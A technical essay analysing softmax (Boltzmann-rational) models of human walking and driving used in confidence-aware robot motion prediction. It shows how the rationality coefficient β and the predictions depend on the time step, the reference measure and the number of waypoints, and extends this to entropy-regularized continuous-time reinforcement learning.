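A driver on a road map chooses at each junction, but a person crossing an open room reaches no junctions, so the modeller has to decide how often the person chooses a direction. Robots that work near people sometimes use a softmax model of walking to predict where someone will be in the next few seconds, and some of them estimate β while the person walks. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method, known as confidence-aware prediction.

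### Estimating β from each step

In their main example, a small quadcopter crosses a room in which someone is walking. Write x for the person's position, g for the goal and u for the displacement during the next time step. The value of a step is

Q(x, u) = −|u| − |x + u − g|.

The first term is the length of the step, and the second is the straight-line distance left to the goal after it. This assumes that the person goes directly to the goal after this one step. The probability of a step is proportional to exp(βQ). The person either walks at about 1 metre per second or stands still.

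After each observed step, the robot updates its beliefs about β by Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in each candidate value by the probability of the step under that value, then rescales the beliefs to add to one. About ten candidate values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, are enough. Between updates, the robot moves the beliefs slightly towards a uniform distribution, so that older steps count for less. To predict, it runs the model forward under each candidate value and averages the results. If the goal is unknown, the robot can keep joint beliefs about β and the goal.

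Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" and interpret it as a measure of how well the robot's model predicts the person, rather than of how rational the person is. Someone who walks around a puddle that the robot can't see will seem irrational under the robot's model, but only because the model leaves out the puddle. When the model predicts badly, β falls, the predictions spread out, and the robot keeps further away. The later journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, by Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, also starts from the premise that no predictive model is perfect.

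To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups. They replayed each walk while a simulated quadcopter flew to its own goal, avoiding any position where it calculated a collision probability above 1 per cent. One version estimated β during the flight, and the other two kept it fixed at 0.05 and 10.

In the first set-up, people walked straight to a goal that was in the robot's model. All three versions kept similar distances from the person and took similar times, although the researchers had expected the version with β = 0.05 to be slower. In the second, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The version that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance, while both versions with a fixed β came closer to the person and took longer. In the third, people walked to two goals that were in the model and then to one that wasn't.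 The distances were again similar, but the version that estimated β was several seconds faster.

This is good evidence for adapting β rather than fixing it at either extreme. The study did not test a fixed value in between, which would have been a harder baseline to beat. The walks were recorded beforehand, so the people in them could not move out of the quadcopter's way.

Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, extended the method to several people and robots. They left the interactions between people out of the model and relied on β to cover for them. In a demonstration with two people and two quadcopters, the predictions became less certain while the people walked around each other, and the quadcopters gave them more room. (The paper describes greater uncertainty as a higher estimate of β, but in its formula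 a lower β makes actions more random.)

### Headings and the time step

The 2018 value function makes predictions depend on the time step h. The short derivation, like the other calculations about walking below, is not taken from a source.

Suppose the person walks at a fixed speed v and is a long way from the goal, at distance D. Let φ be the angle between the person's heading and the direct line to the goal. A step has length vh and reduces the remaining distance by about vh cos φ, so

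Q ≈ −vh − D + vh cos φ.

The first two terms are the same for every heading and cancel in the softmax. If the reference measure is flat in the heading angle, headings have a density proportional to

exp(βvh cos φ).

Statisticians call this the von Mises distribution, a bell curve wrapped around a circle. Only the product βvh affects its shape. The person's average progress towards the goal is v times the average of cos φ, which is

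v × ∫ cos φ exp(βvh cos φ) dφ / ∫ exp(βvh cos φ) dφ.

The next table gives the result for β = 10 and v = 1 metre per second. The last column is for someone with β = 0, who picks a new heading at random at every step. This person's root-mean-square distance from the starting point after T seconds is v√(Th).

| Time step | βvh | Average progress, β = 10 | Average distance gained in 3 s, β = 10 | Typical distance from start after 3 s, β = 0 |
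|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 | 0.89 m/s | 2.7 m | 1.22 m |
| 0.1 s | 1 | 0.45 m/s | 1.3 m | 0.55 m |
| 0.01 s | 0.1 | 0.05 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.17 m |

With steps of a hundredth of a second, the model predicts that a person with β = 10, the "high-confidence" setting, will hardly get anywhere, because Q compares one step at a time and assumes perfect walking afterwards. A half-second step directly away from the goal takes the person half a metre in the wrong direction, and they must walk another half metre to return, so the total walk is 2vh = 1 metre longer than if they had stepped towards the goal. A wrong step of 0.01 seconds adds only 2 centimetres. Multiplying that difference by β gives 0.2 in the exponent, which is too little to make the person choose well, and they make the same poor choice a hundred times a second.

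Q contains the shortest remaining distance instead of a log-sum value, so the separate choices don't combine into a softmax over whole routes, as they do in recursive logit. The shift towards random movement is one case of a general limit for small time steps.

The β = 0 column shows a safety problem. The robot is supposed to become cautious when β is low, because the person could be anywhere. But someone who picks a new random heading a hundred times a second stays close to the starting point, so the model predicts with some confidence that they'll be within about 20 centimetres of it three seconds later. A real person walking to a place the robot doesn't know about will be 3 metres away by then.

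This might help explain two of Fisac and colleagues' less expected results. A low β did not slow the quadcopter down in the first set-up or keep it further from people in the second. If the predictions form a cloud around the person's present position, they cover little of the room and give little warning that the person is coming. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one example illustrated in the paper, the quadcopter with the low β makes a large detour. The experiments compared values of β at a given time step, so they don't show whether this explanation is right.

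Fisac and colleagues address a related problem in their collision check. If the probability of a collision is 1 per cent at each time step and the steps are independent, the probability of a collision within 3 seconds is 6 per cent with half-second steps (1 − 0.99⁶) and 95 per cent with 0.01-second steps (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They reject independence as unrealistic and too conservative, because people move continuously, and instead use the highest probability at any single moment, which is 1 per cent in both cases. However, their walking model still draws a new heading at every step, independently of the last one.

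### Standing still

Someone who stands still for one step walks no distance and remains at distance D from the goal, so Q = −D. For someone who walks straight towards the goal, Q = −vh − (D − vh) = −D. The two options tie because the value function penalizes distance but not time.

Now let the person choose between standing still and walking in one of n evenly spaced directions. Relative to standing still, a heading φ has weight exp(βvh(cos φ − 1)), so the probability of standing still is

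1 / (1 + Σ exp(βvh(cos φ − 1))), summing over the n headings.

At βvh = 5, if the analyst increases the number of headings from 8 to 64 and changes nothing else, the sum rises from 1.48 to 11.7. The probability of standing still therefore falls from about 40 per cent to about 8 per cent, and average progress rises from 0.54 to 0.82 metres per second.

As in the loan example, a stand-alone option competes with a continuum of options, and the modeller has to choose the continuum's total weight. Here the number of headings on the grid sets that weight.

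A higher β makes the problem worse. As β grows, the probabilities of all other headings fall toward zero, leaving standing still and walking straight to the goal with a probability of one half each. If none of the grid's headings points exactly at the goal, standing still is the single best option, and the model predicts that a perfectly rational person never moves. So when someone walks briskly and directly to the goal, the robot raises its estimate of β, which also raises the predicted probability that they will stop.

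A penalty for time breaks the tie. If each second before arrival adds a penalty of c, standing still for one step of length h is worse than walking straight ahead by ch. Fisac and colleagues include elapsed time in the quadcopter's objective, but not in the person's. The effect of the penalty still depends on the time step. At β = 10 and c = 1, the weight of standing still is e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent, of the weight of walking straight ahead with half-second steps, and e^(−0.1), or 90 per cent, with steps of 0.01 seconds.

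### Speed and heading, or velocity

If people can also vary their speed, up to a maximum V, the modeller has to choose a reference measure over speeds. One analyst describes movement by speed and heading, and uses a uniform measure over both. Another describes it by the components of velocity along the room's walls, and uses a uniform measure over the disc of velocities with speed at most V.

A thin ring of velocities with speed v has an area proportional to v, so v is the Jacobian factor between the two descriptions. At β = 0, the first analyst's average speed is V/2. For the second it is

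∫ v × v dv / ∫ v dv = (V³/3) / (V²/2) = 2V/3.

With a top speed V of 1.5 metres per second, the average speed is 0.75 metres per second for the first analyst and 1 metre per second for the second. The average squared speeds are V²/3 and V²/2, so after many random steps the second analyst's predictions will cover an area about 50 per cent larger, and the robot will have to give the person that much more space.

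In earlier examples, the reference measure mattered less as β grew, because the chooser settled on the single best option. The 2018 value function has no single best option if speed is free, since every step straight towards the goal has the same value, whatever its length. A heading error of φ lowers the value by about vhφ²/2, so at a high β the range of likely headings is proportional to 1/√v. The first analyst therefore gets a speed density proportional to 1/√v and an average speed of V/3. The second analyst's extra factor of v makes the density proportional to √v and the average 3V/5. The ratio of the second average to the first is 4/3 for a completely random walker and 9/5 for a nearly perfect one.

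### Faster predictions and finer steps

The early versions of the method were slow because they went through every position a person could be in. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, March 2026) describes a program that follows thousands of simulated walkers in parallel on a graphics processor. The program draws a value of β and a goal for each walker from the current beliefs, then draws the walker's movements step by step from the softmax. With 8,192 walkers, ten possible goals and 96 combinations of speed and heading, a prediction ten steps ahead took 8 milliseconds, about 300 times faster than a plain version on an ordinary processor.

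Lu and colleagues say one advantage of this speed is that it allows finer time steps, so a planner can respond to subtle changes in how people move. Their timing test varied the number of steps but not the step length, and their tests with a real robot used six steps of 0.5 seconds. They report no results on how shorter steps affect the predictions.

The paper's example of a value function is

Q = −|z − g|² − |u|²,

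where z is the person's position and u is the control, made up of speed and heading. As printed, the first term doesn't depend on the control, so it cancels in the softmax and the goal has no influence on where the person walks. Presumably the program uses the position after the step. In that case, the squared distance to the goal is D² − 2Dvh cos φ + v²h², and headings have a density proportional to

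exp(2βDvh cos φ).

This again depends on the time step h. With β = 0.5, a value from the paper's example, a person who walks at 1 metre per second and is 5 metres from the goal makes average progress of 0.76 metres per second with half-second steps, but 0.12 with steps of 0.05 seconds. The same person also looks less rational close to the goal than far from it, because the distance D multiplies β. If |u|² stands for the squared speed, the gain from walking shrinks with the step but this penalty doesn't. The speed with the highest value is then Dh/(1 + h²), which falls from 2 to 0.25 metres per second between the same two step lengths. An engineer who used the faster program to shorten the time step and changed nothing else would therefore predict much slower people.

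To get finer predictions without this effect, the program can still draw a new movement every half second and fill in the positions between draws by assuming that people keep their speed and heading.

In the tests, a wheeled robot patrolled a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room while up to five people walked between goals that the robot had to infer. At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions covered most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by giving high speeds a value of minus infinity whenever the camera showed that a person was standing still, so the softmax gave those speeds practically no probability.

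This fix removes fast movements from the reference measure for people who are stationary. That is reasonable over half a second, since people need time to speed up, but adjusting β can't correct the assumption when it's wrong. If someone does set off quickly, that movement has practically zero probability under every candidate value of β, so observing it doesn't help the robot choose between them.

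The robot then moved through the room at an average of 0.7 metres per second with one planner and at up to 1.1 with another. It had some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. Some predicted paths went straight through obstacles, and the model does not account for the way people often adjusted their paths to the robot. No comparison shows whether the time step, the set of controls or the fix for stationary people contributed to the near-misses.

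### What re-estimating β absorbs

A robot that estimates β online can compensate for the direct effect of the time step h on headings. The distribution of headings depends only on βvh, so if h is divided by ten and the observed headings are just as spread out, the estimate of β rises tenfold and the distribution stays the same. If someone walking at 1 metre per second has headings that fit βvh = 5, the inferred β is 10 for steps of 0.5 seconds, 50 for 0.1 seconds and 500 for 0.01 seconds.

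This dependence on the time step favours reading β as model confidence rather than as rationality, because a trait of the person shouldn't change fiftyfold with the robot's software. Such a change is acceptable in a tuning parameter as long as nobody compares its values between systems that use different time steps. For the same reason, 0.05 and 10 represent low and high confidence only for a particular time step.

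But the list of candidate values has to extend far enough. If it stops at 10 and the steps last 0.01 seconds, no candidate predicts progress faster than 0.05 metres per second. Short steps also weaken the evidence that should lower the robot's confidence. If the person walks at right angles to the expected direction for half a second and the robot compares β = 10 with β = 0.05, a single step of 0.5 seconds shifts the odds by a factor of 27 in favour of the low value. The factor is 3.3 with five steps of 0.1 seconds and 1.1 with fifty steps of 0.01 seconds.

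The robot must also observe and predict with the same time step. The camera in Lu and colleagues' experiment tracks people at 30 frames per second, so a robot using it could estimate the heading anew every thirtieth of a second. If the robot inferred β from those headings and then predicted in half-second steps, βvh would be 15 times too large.

Even a well-estimated β leaves the problem of independent headings. Each step moves the person sideways by vh sin φ. At βvh = 5, the average of sin² φ is 0.179, so after T seconds the sideways displacement has a standard deviation of

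v √(0.179 × hT).

For a prediction 3 seconds ahead at 1 metre per second, that is 52 centimetres with half-second steps, 23 with steps of 0.1 seconds and 7 with steps of 0.01 seconds. If people kept the same heading for the whole 3 seconds, the figure would be 1.27 metres for any time step. So after β has adjusted, a model with short steps predicts the right average progress but much too narrow a range of paths. Uncertainty about the goal widens the predictions again, but only towards places on the robot's list.

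That uncertainty also disappears too fast. Suppose a person sees two possible goals 60 degrees apart and walks straight towards one of them. Each step multiplies the odds in favour of that goal by exp(βvh(1 − cos 60°)). At a fixed β of 10, half a second of walking gives odds of 12 to 1, whatever the time step. If β instead varies with the time step so that βvh stays at 5, the odds are still 12 to 1 with one half-second step, but about 270,000 to 1 with five steps of 0.1 seconds. Changing β alone can therefore make either the predicted speed or the inferences about goals independent of the time step, but not both.

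The rate at which the robot forgets also depends on the time step. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) uses a rule from the earlier work in which the belief returns to its starting value with a small probability ε at each step. Without new observations, the difference from the starting belief shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε per step. If ε is 0.05, 90 per cent of the difference remains after one second with half-second steps, but only 0.6 per cent remains with steps of 0.01 seconds. This is easy to fix by setting ε per second instead of per step.

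Re-estimating β doesn't fix the standing-still problem. Standing still ties with walking straight ahead at every β, and with 8 headings its probability never falls below 1/9. Re-estimating β also can't reconcile a measure that is flat in speed and heading with one that is flat in velocity, because they imply different average speeds both at β = 0 and at very high β. Neither measure fits someone who usually walks at close to top speed at either extreme of β.

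### Setting the spread directly

Some later work sets the spread of headings directly instead of deriving it from β and a value function. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) gives headings a normal distribution around the goal direction, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. Average progress is then about 73 per cent of walking speed, whatever the length of the time step. The 2018 model would need a β of 4.5 with half-second steps, and 225 with steps of 0.01 seconds, to produce the same progress.

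Their method also avoids averaging over independent headings. It keeps every heading whose probability density exceeds a threshold, treats them as equally possible, and computes the set of places the person could reach by following them. Someone who drifts steadily to one side therefore stays inside the predicted set. In one test, a person walked between two goals, towards a third that the robot didn't know about. A robot using ordinary Bayesian predictions collided with the person, while one using the set went around.

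The threshold applies to a density, so which headings it keeps depends on the coordinate. A threshold of 0.2 per radian keeps a range of headings around the goal, but 0.2 per degree would exclude every heading, because the density of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 45 degrees never exceeds 0.009 per degree. Converting the threshold to the new units solves this, but if a coordinate stretches some headings more than others, no single threshold will in general keep the same set.

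Their updating rule has an explicit time scale. The belief moves towards the result of Bayes' rule at a rate γ, which they interpret as the frequency of observations. In one example, the robot starts with a 90 per cent belief that the person chooses headings at random, but the person is walking nearly straight. The robot takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds, depending on the exact headings, to become 90 per cent sure that the person isn't walking at random. The equation shows that these times change with the observation rate.

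Nakamura and Bansal apply the idea of model confidence to cars. A neural network predicts a human driver's steering and acceleration as a normal distribution, and they divide its covariance by β, which lies between a small positive number and 1. At β = 1 the robot uses the network's forecast unchanged, and lower values widen it. This gives β a fixed reference point that the 2018 model lacks. The network learned from positions recorded every half second, so the spread at β = 1 reflects how much drivers vary over that interval.

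Nakamura and Bansal tested the method on two recorded scenes where they expected the network to do badly: a driver making a U-turn from the far lane, and a driver running a stop sign. With confidence estimation, the simulated car detected the danger about 50 metres before the stop line in both scenes and stopped safely. Without it, the car detected the danger only about 10 metres before the line in one scene and 6 metres in the other, and crashed both times. They tuned the lowest permitted β by hand on these same scenes, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would work.

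The reference measure returns in this version whenever β is below 1. Dividing the covariance of a normal distribution by β is the same as raising its density p to the power β and rescaling. Suppose a second analyst does this in another coordinate, with Jacobian factor ρ. In that coordinate the density is p/ρ, and the analyst raises it to the power β. Converting back multiplies the result by ρ, which gives

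p^β × ρ^(1 − β).

At β = 1 the Jacobian factor disappears, and both analysts make the same forecast. At β = 0.03, the lowest value in the two scenes, nearly the full factor applies. A linear change of coordinates, such as a change of units, makes no difference because ρ is constant. But if one analyst uses steering rate and the other uses a nonlinear function of it, their forecasts of the driver will differ most when the robot has the least confidence in the network.

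## Softmax choice as the time step shrinks to zero

The walking model predicted almost no progress once its time steps were short enough, because such brief steps have nearly equal values and a softmax with a fixed β then chooses among them almost at random. The cause is not specific to walking. (The derivations and worked examples from here on have no source behind them, unless one is named.)

### The advantage rate

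Let r(s, a) be the reward per second for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) the velocity at which the action moves the state. A reward one second later counts for γ times as much as a reward now. Someone who holds a for h seconds earns about r(s, a)h and ends up in state s + F(s, a)h. With V for the value of a state, the value of the action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a)h + γ^h V(s + F(s, a)h) ≈ V(s) + hA(s, a),

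where A(s, a) = r(s, a) + F(s, a)·∇V(s) + V(s) log γ.

A is the advantage rate. It measures how fast an action gains or loses value, per second, compared with the value of the state. V(s) is the same for every action, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves

p(da | s) ∝ exp(βhA(s, a)) m(da).

If β stays fixed while h shrinks, the exponent goes to zero and p approaches the reference measure m. For example, if two actions have equal weight under m, their advantage rates differ by 2, and β is 5, then the odds in favour of the better action are e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, at h = 1. They fall to e, or about 2.7 to 1, at h = 0.1, and to about 1.1 to 1 at h = 0.01.

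Suppose the driver from the first example picks a new speed between 5 and 35 metres per second every h seconds, with an advantage rate of −(v − 20)²/50 and β = 1. At h = 0.01, even the worst speed has 96 per cent of the weight of the best one. If the reference measure is flat in speed, the average speed is 20, which matches the driver's preference only because 20 is the middle of the range. If it is flat in seconds per metre, the average is close to ln 7/(1/5 − 1/35), or 11.4 metres per second, almost regardless of the driver's preference.

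This limit requires a bounded advantage rate and a reference measure with the same finite total in every state. Suppose the total M(s) varies because a person has more options in some states than in others. The log-sum value then gains (1/β) log M(s) at every step, and there are 1/h steps per second, so V grows like W(s)/h for some function W. The term βhF·∇V becomes βF·∇W, which doesn't shrink, while βhr still goes to zero. In the limit, the person seeks out states with many options and ignores the reward.

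Nguyen (2026), in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow*, shows a related breakdown in the usual way of computing the state value V. As the time step shrinks to zero, each update leaves V unchanged, so the algorithm learns nothing. This is exactly true only if the set of actions has volume 1. For a robot with six motors, each running from −1 to 1, the volume is 64, and every update adds log 64 ≈ 4.2 times the temperature to the value of every state. At 100 updates a second, that comes to about 416 times the temperature per second. This is harmless as long as the motors have the same range in every state.

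Leemon Baird noticed in 1994 that action values become indistinguishable as the time step shrinks. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved under smoothness assumptions that the gap between Q and V shrinks in proportion to h. They studied Q-learning, in which a program estimates Q and takes the action with the highest estimate. The exact values still rank the actions correctly for any positive h, but when h is small, small estimation errors are enough to change the ranking. In their experiments, two standard algorithms performed much worse with short time steps, while a version that learned (Q − V)/h directly still performed well. With a fixed β, softmax choices become random as h shrinks, even when Q is known exactly.

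### Paying for entropy by the second

A softmax maximizes expected value plus a bonus for entropy, and a fixed β means that the bonus has the same size at every step. A chooser who acts a hundred times a second collects a hundred bonuses a second, while the reward per second stays the same. The remedy is to pay for entropy by the second. Let the bonus over a step of length h be λh times the entropy. The density that maximizes expected value plus bonus is then

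p ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/(λh)) ∝ exp(A(s, a)/λ).

The formula no longer contains the time step h. The rationality coefficient is β = 1/(λh), so halving the time step doubles β. With λ = 1, the driver's speeds follow the same bell curve centered on 20, with a standard deviation of about 5, whatever the length of the time step.

Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, put the entropy bonus directly into a continuous-time control problem. The optimal density of actions, in the form that applies when actions don't affect the noise in the system, is

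p(a | s) ∝ exp([r(s, a) + F(s, a)·∇V(s)]/λ).

Control theorists call the expression in square brackets the Hamiltonian, usually with some further terms that don't depend on the action. The expression adds the immediate reward rate to the rate at which the action moves the state towards more valuable ones. A density of this form, the exponential of a quantity divided by a temperature, is called a Gibbs density. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (2022) builds a learning method on the same exponent. It calls the advantage rate the q-function and proves that a Gibbs density based on the current policy's q-function improves on that policy.

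When the state responds linearly to the action and the reward is quadratic, Wang and colleagues find that the optimal density is Gaussian, with a mean that doesn't depend on λ and a variance proportional to λ. They take this to justify the common practice of exploring with Gaussian noise, and to cleanly separate pursuing reward (the mean) from exploring (the variance). But both conclusions depend on measuring entropy relative to ordinary length in the action's own coordinate. If we measure the driver's entropy in seconds per metre, the density of speeds gains the factor 1/v². It is then no longer Gaussian, and its mean changes with λ, from 16.9 metres per second at λ = 1 to 19.7 at λ = 0.1. Sethi and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by penalizing divergence from a stated reference measure, again per unit of time.

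Making β proportional to 1/h removes the main effect of the time step but not every effect. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that programs usually give the first reward full weight, as if it arrived at the start of a step, although it arrives at the end. With a fixed time step, this multiplies all returns by γ^(−h), which they rightly call inconsequential for a controller that maximizes. For a softmax, though, multiplying every return by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by that constant. If γ is 0.5 per second and steps last a second, the usual convention doubles every return, so an analyst who fits β to someone's choices gets half the value that correct discounting would give. With steps of a tenth of a second, the error is about 7 per cent.

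### Why rapid redraws average out

The repaired model has a stable distribution of actions, but the range of paths still narrows as h shrinks, as it did for the walker when the robot re-estimated β. If the driver draws a new speed every h seconds, the distance covered in T seconds has a standard deviation of about 5√(hT). Over a minute, that is 38 metres with one-second steps and 4 metres with 0.01-second steps. As h approaches zero, the car travels at the mean speed.

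The reference measure still matters in this limit because it helps determine the mean speed. The driver covers 1,200 metres in a minute if the measure is flat in speed, but about 1,016 metres if it is flat in seconds per metre, with equally little variation in both cases.

More precisely, the effects of the actions average out, rather than the actions themselves. A sailing boat that spends half its time at 45 degrees to the left of the wind and half at 45 degrees to the right moves straight upwind on average, at 71 per cent of its speed. No single heading would do this, and the average heading, straight into the wind, would stop the boat.

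Wang and colleagues justify the averaging by imagining many independent copies of the same system, each with its own random action. By the law of large numbers, the average movement of the copies approaches the mean over the policy. This argument doesn't establish whether a single system with rapid redraws behaves the same way. Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025), in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain why one can't answer that question by redrawing at every instant. That would take uncountably many independent draws, and unless the draws are constant, they can't form a function of time regular enough to integrate, so the resulting motion is undefined.

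They instead study a system that moves continuously while holding each action, drawn at a point of a time grid, until the next point. As the grid gets finer, the distribution of the system's state approaches that of a system driven by the averaged effects of the actions. With smooth enough dynamics and policies, the error in the expected value of a smooth function of the state, such as the squared distance from a target, is at most proportional to the time step h. For a given sequence of random actions, the error in this expected value is of order √h with high probability. The path also converges at the rate √h if the actions don't affect the noise in the system. This agrees with the driver example, where a step 100 times shorter reduces the spread tenfold.

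If actions do affect the noise, Jia and colleagues show that the distribution still converges but the path doesn't. Suppose someone repeatedly picks a volatility of 1 or 3 with equal probability, and a position x moves as Brownian motion (continuous random motion with independent increments) with that volatility. Variances average, so the limiting volatility is √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.24, although the mean choice is 2. After t seconds, the expected squared difference between the actual position and the position in the averaged model, driven by the same noise, is

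t × ½[(√5 − 1)² + (3 − √5)²] ≈ 1.06t,

however fast the person redraws.

In the linear-quadratic case with entropy measured in the action's own coordinate, λ affects only the variance of the actions, and averaging over rapid redraws removes that variance from the path. Two people with very different values of λ would then move identically, so an analyst couldn't infer their rationality from their paths. Real people's movements vary much more than this, which suggests that they don't redraw their actions independently many times a second.

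Random actions can persist instead. Tallec and colleagues recommend an existing scheme of this kind for exploring with continuous actions, in which the noise follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random quantity that keeps drifting back towards zero at a set rate per second. Suppose the driver's deviation from 20 metres per second has a standard deviation of 5 and a memory of 5 seconds, meaning that its correlation with its earlier value falls by a factor of e every 5 seconds. The variance of the distance covered in a minute is then

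2 × 25 × 5 × (60 − 5) = 13,750 square metres,

leaving out a negligible term. The standard deviation is 117 metres for any short time step, about the same as if the driver drew a new speed every 10 seconds. The memory is a new assumption about the driver, but unlike h it is one that speed recordings can test. A modeller could also let decisions arrive at a finite rate, as some economists do.

### A temperature schedule for controllers

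An engineer who trains a controller with an entropy bonus has to choose λ as well as h. A high λ makes the controller waste reward on random actions. A low λ concentrates its actions on a small region, which makes its behaviour more sensitive to the time step. Pham, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Discretization Error from Regularized Reinforcement Learning to Continuous-Time Stochastic Control*, bound the total loss. They take the policy that is optimal for the problem with time step h and entropy bonus λ, apply it to the real continuous system, and compare its value with the best possible. Up to a constant factor, the loss is at most

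λ|ln λ| + λ^(−N) h|ln h|,

where N is the number of dimensions of the action. The first term is the cost of randomness, and the second is the cost of discrete time. The factor λ^(−N) comes from the height of the Gibbs density. With temperature λ, the density can concentrate in a region about λ wide in each dimension, so its peak can be as high as λ^(−N).

Ignoring logarithms, the two terms balance when λ = h^(1/(N+1)), and the bound on the loss is then also of order h^(1/(N+1)). With a time step of 0.01 and ignoring constants, λ would be 0.1 for a single control and 0.52 for a robot with six motors. Halving the bound, again ignoring logarithms, requires a time step 4 times shorter for the single control and 128 times shorter for the robot.

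Because λ falls with h, the coefficient β = 1/(λh) grows faster than 1/h as h shrinks. For a single control, reducing the time step from 0.1 to 0.01 raises β from 32 to 1,000, whereas with a constant λ it would rise only tenfold.

The theorem assumes a bounded set of actions, noise that the actions don't affect, and sufficiently strong discounting. Pham and colleagues suggest that h^(1/(N+1)) may be the best rate any algorithm with an entropy bonus can achieve, but an upper bound can't prove this, and they call the schedule optimal only if the bound is sharp. They also cite a method without an entropy bonus whose error is proportional to h.

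This schedule is a guide to making a controller perform well. It is no evidence that a person's temperature is h^(1/(N+1)), or that people become more consistent when someone records them more often. The theorem compares policies only by their value, so it doesn't guarantee that they behave similarly. Pham and colleagues give a noiseless example in which the reward ripples along a line and the best direction flips every half-ripple. A controller that reacts continuously gets trapped near its starting point. One that reacts once per step, with steps exactly one ripple long, lands on the same part of the ripple each time and travels at full speed forever. The two controllers have nearly the same value, so a designer could accept either, but at least one of them would be badly wrong as a description of what a person does.

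### Counting waypoints

Modelling a whole trajectory as a single choice avoids repeated draws, but the model still depends on the time step through the number of points that describe the trajectory. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses such a model for people who guide a seven-joint robot arm. The density of a person's whole sequence of inputs, relative to ordinary volume, is proportional to exp(−β × cost). The robot infers β together with the cost function. As in confidence-aware prediction, it treats a low β as a sign that its model leaves something out, such as a preference for keeping cups close to the table.

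The number of waypoints has a simple effect on β. Describe a trajectory ξ by n waypoints in d dimensions, dn numbers in all, and suppose the cost is quadratic around the best trajectory ξ*:

cost(ξ) = cost(ξ*) + ½(ξ − ξ*)ᵀH(ξ − ξ*).

The normalizer is a Gaussian integral over dn numbers, equal to exp(−β cost(ξ*)) × (2π/β)^(dn/2) / √(det H). If the demonstration costs C more than the best trajectory, its log-likelihood is

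−βC + (dn/2) log β + a term without β.

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = dn/(2C).

If the cost C approximates an integral over time, describing the same smooth movement with twice as many waypoints leaves C almost unchanged, so the inferred β doubles.

The next table gives figures for a seven-joint arm and a demonstration with an excess cost of 10. The last column compares two candidate cost functions that have the same curvature but give the demonstration excess costs of 10 and 11. If the analyst fits β separately for each, the odds in favour of the first are (11/10)^(dn/2).

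| Waypoints | Inferred β | Standard error of β | Odds between the two cost functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 0.8 | 790 to 1 |
| 40 | 14 | 1.2 | 620,000 to 1 |
| 200 | 70 | 2.6 | about 10²⁹ to 1 |

The model treats every waypoint as separate evidence, although a person who is 2 centimetres too high at one waypoint will be about 2 centimetres too high at the next. An analyst who uses more waypoints therefore becomes more certain of a β that depends on the number of waypoints, and far too certain about the person's preferences.

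Keeping β fixed at 7 would hold the odds at e^7, or about 1,100 to 1, for any number of waypoints, but the predictions would go wrong. The model's expected excess cost, dn/(2β), would rise from 10 with 20 waypoints to 100 with 200. A flat measure over waypoints gives almost all its weight to jagged paths, and adding waypoints allows more jaggedness. People's arms don't move that jaggedly, so when a path has many waypoints, a high β mostly reflects the smoothness of human movement.

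Calibration doesn't remove this dependence. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a phase in which the robot tells a person which reward to pursue, collects feedback such as demonstrations or comparisons, and picks the β that makes the feedback most likely. If someone prefers the better of two trajectories 73 per cent of the time when the costs differ by 1, then β is 1 for any number of waypoints, but the β from the same person's demonstrations would be dn/(2C). A difference between the two values could reflect how well people compare and demonstrate, but the analyst could also produce it by changing n. A calibrated β is safe to reuse only for the same kind of feedback and the same number of waypoints.

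### Diffusions as reference measures

Flat measures over more and more waypoints have no useful limit, because there is no equivalent of ordinary volume in infinitely many dimensions. Path-integral control, a family of methods for controlling noisy systems, instead uses a reference measure that has a useful limit, the distribution of random paths the system would follow if nobody steered it. These paths form a diffusion, which is a continuous random motion. In the simplest case, Brownian motion, each waypoint differs from the previous one by a Gaussian step with variance σ²h, where σ is the noise level.

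This randomness persists as h shrinks because of how its variance scales with h. Randomly drawn velocities with standard deviation s contribute a variance of s²h² per step, or s²hT over T seconds, which goes to zero as h does. The diffusion contributes σ²h per step, or σ²T over T seconds, whatever the time step. Nguyen draws the same distinction between random actions, which average into the drift, and noise with variance proportional to the time step, which accumulates into Brownian motion.

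Relative to the diffusion, the density of a path is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost is an integral over the positions along the path. Suppose a driver tries to stay in the middle of a lane, x is the distance from the middle in metres, and the cost is ½x² per second. If the driver starts in the middle, the normalizer for T seconds approaches a standard result for Brownian motion,

Z = 1/√(cosh(σ√β T)),

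which doesn't contain n. The model predicts that the driver returns to the middle at a rate of σ√β per second, and that x has a long-run variance of σ/(2√β). If the observed standard deviation of x is s, setting s² equal to this variance gives

β = σ²/(4s⁴).

For s = 0.2 metres, β is 1.6 if σ is 0.1 metres per square root of a second, and 6.3 if σ is 0.2. The value of β no longer depends on the number of waypoints, but it does depend on the assumed noise level σ.

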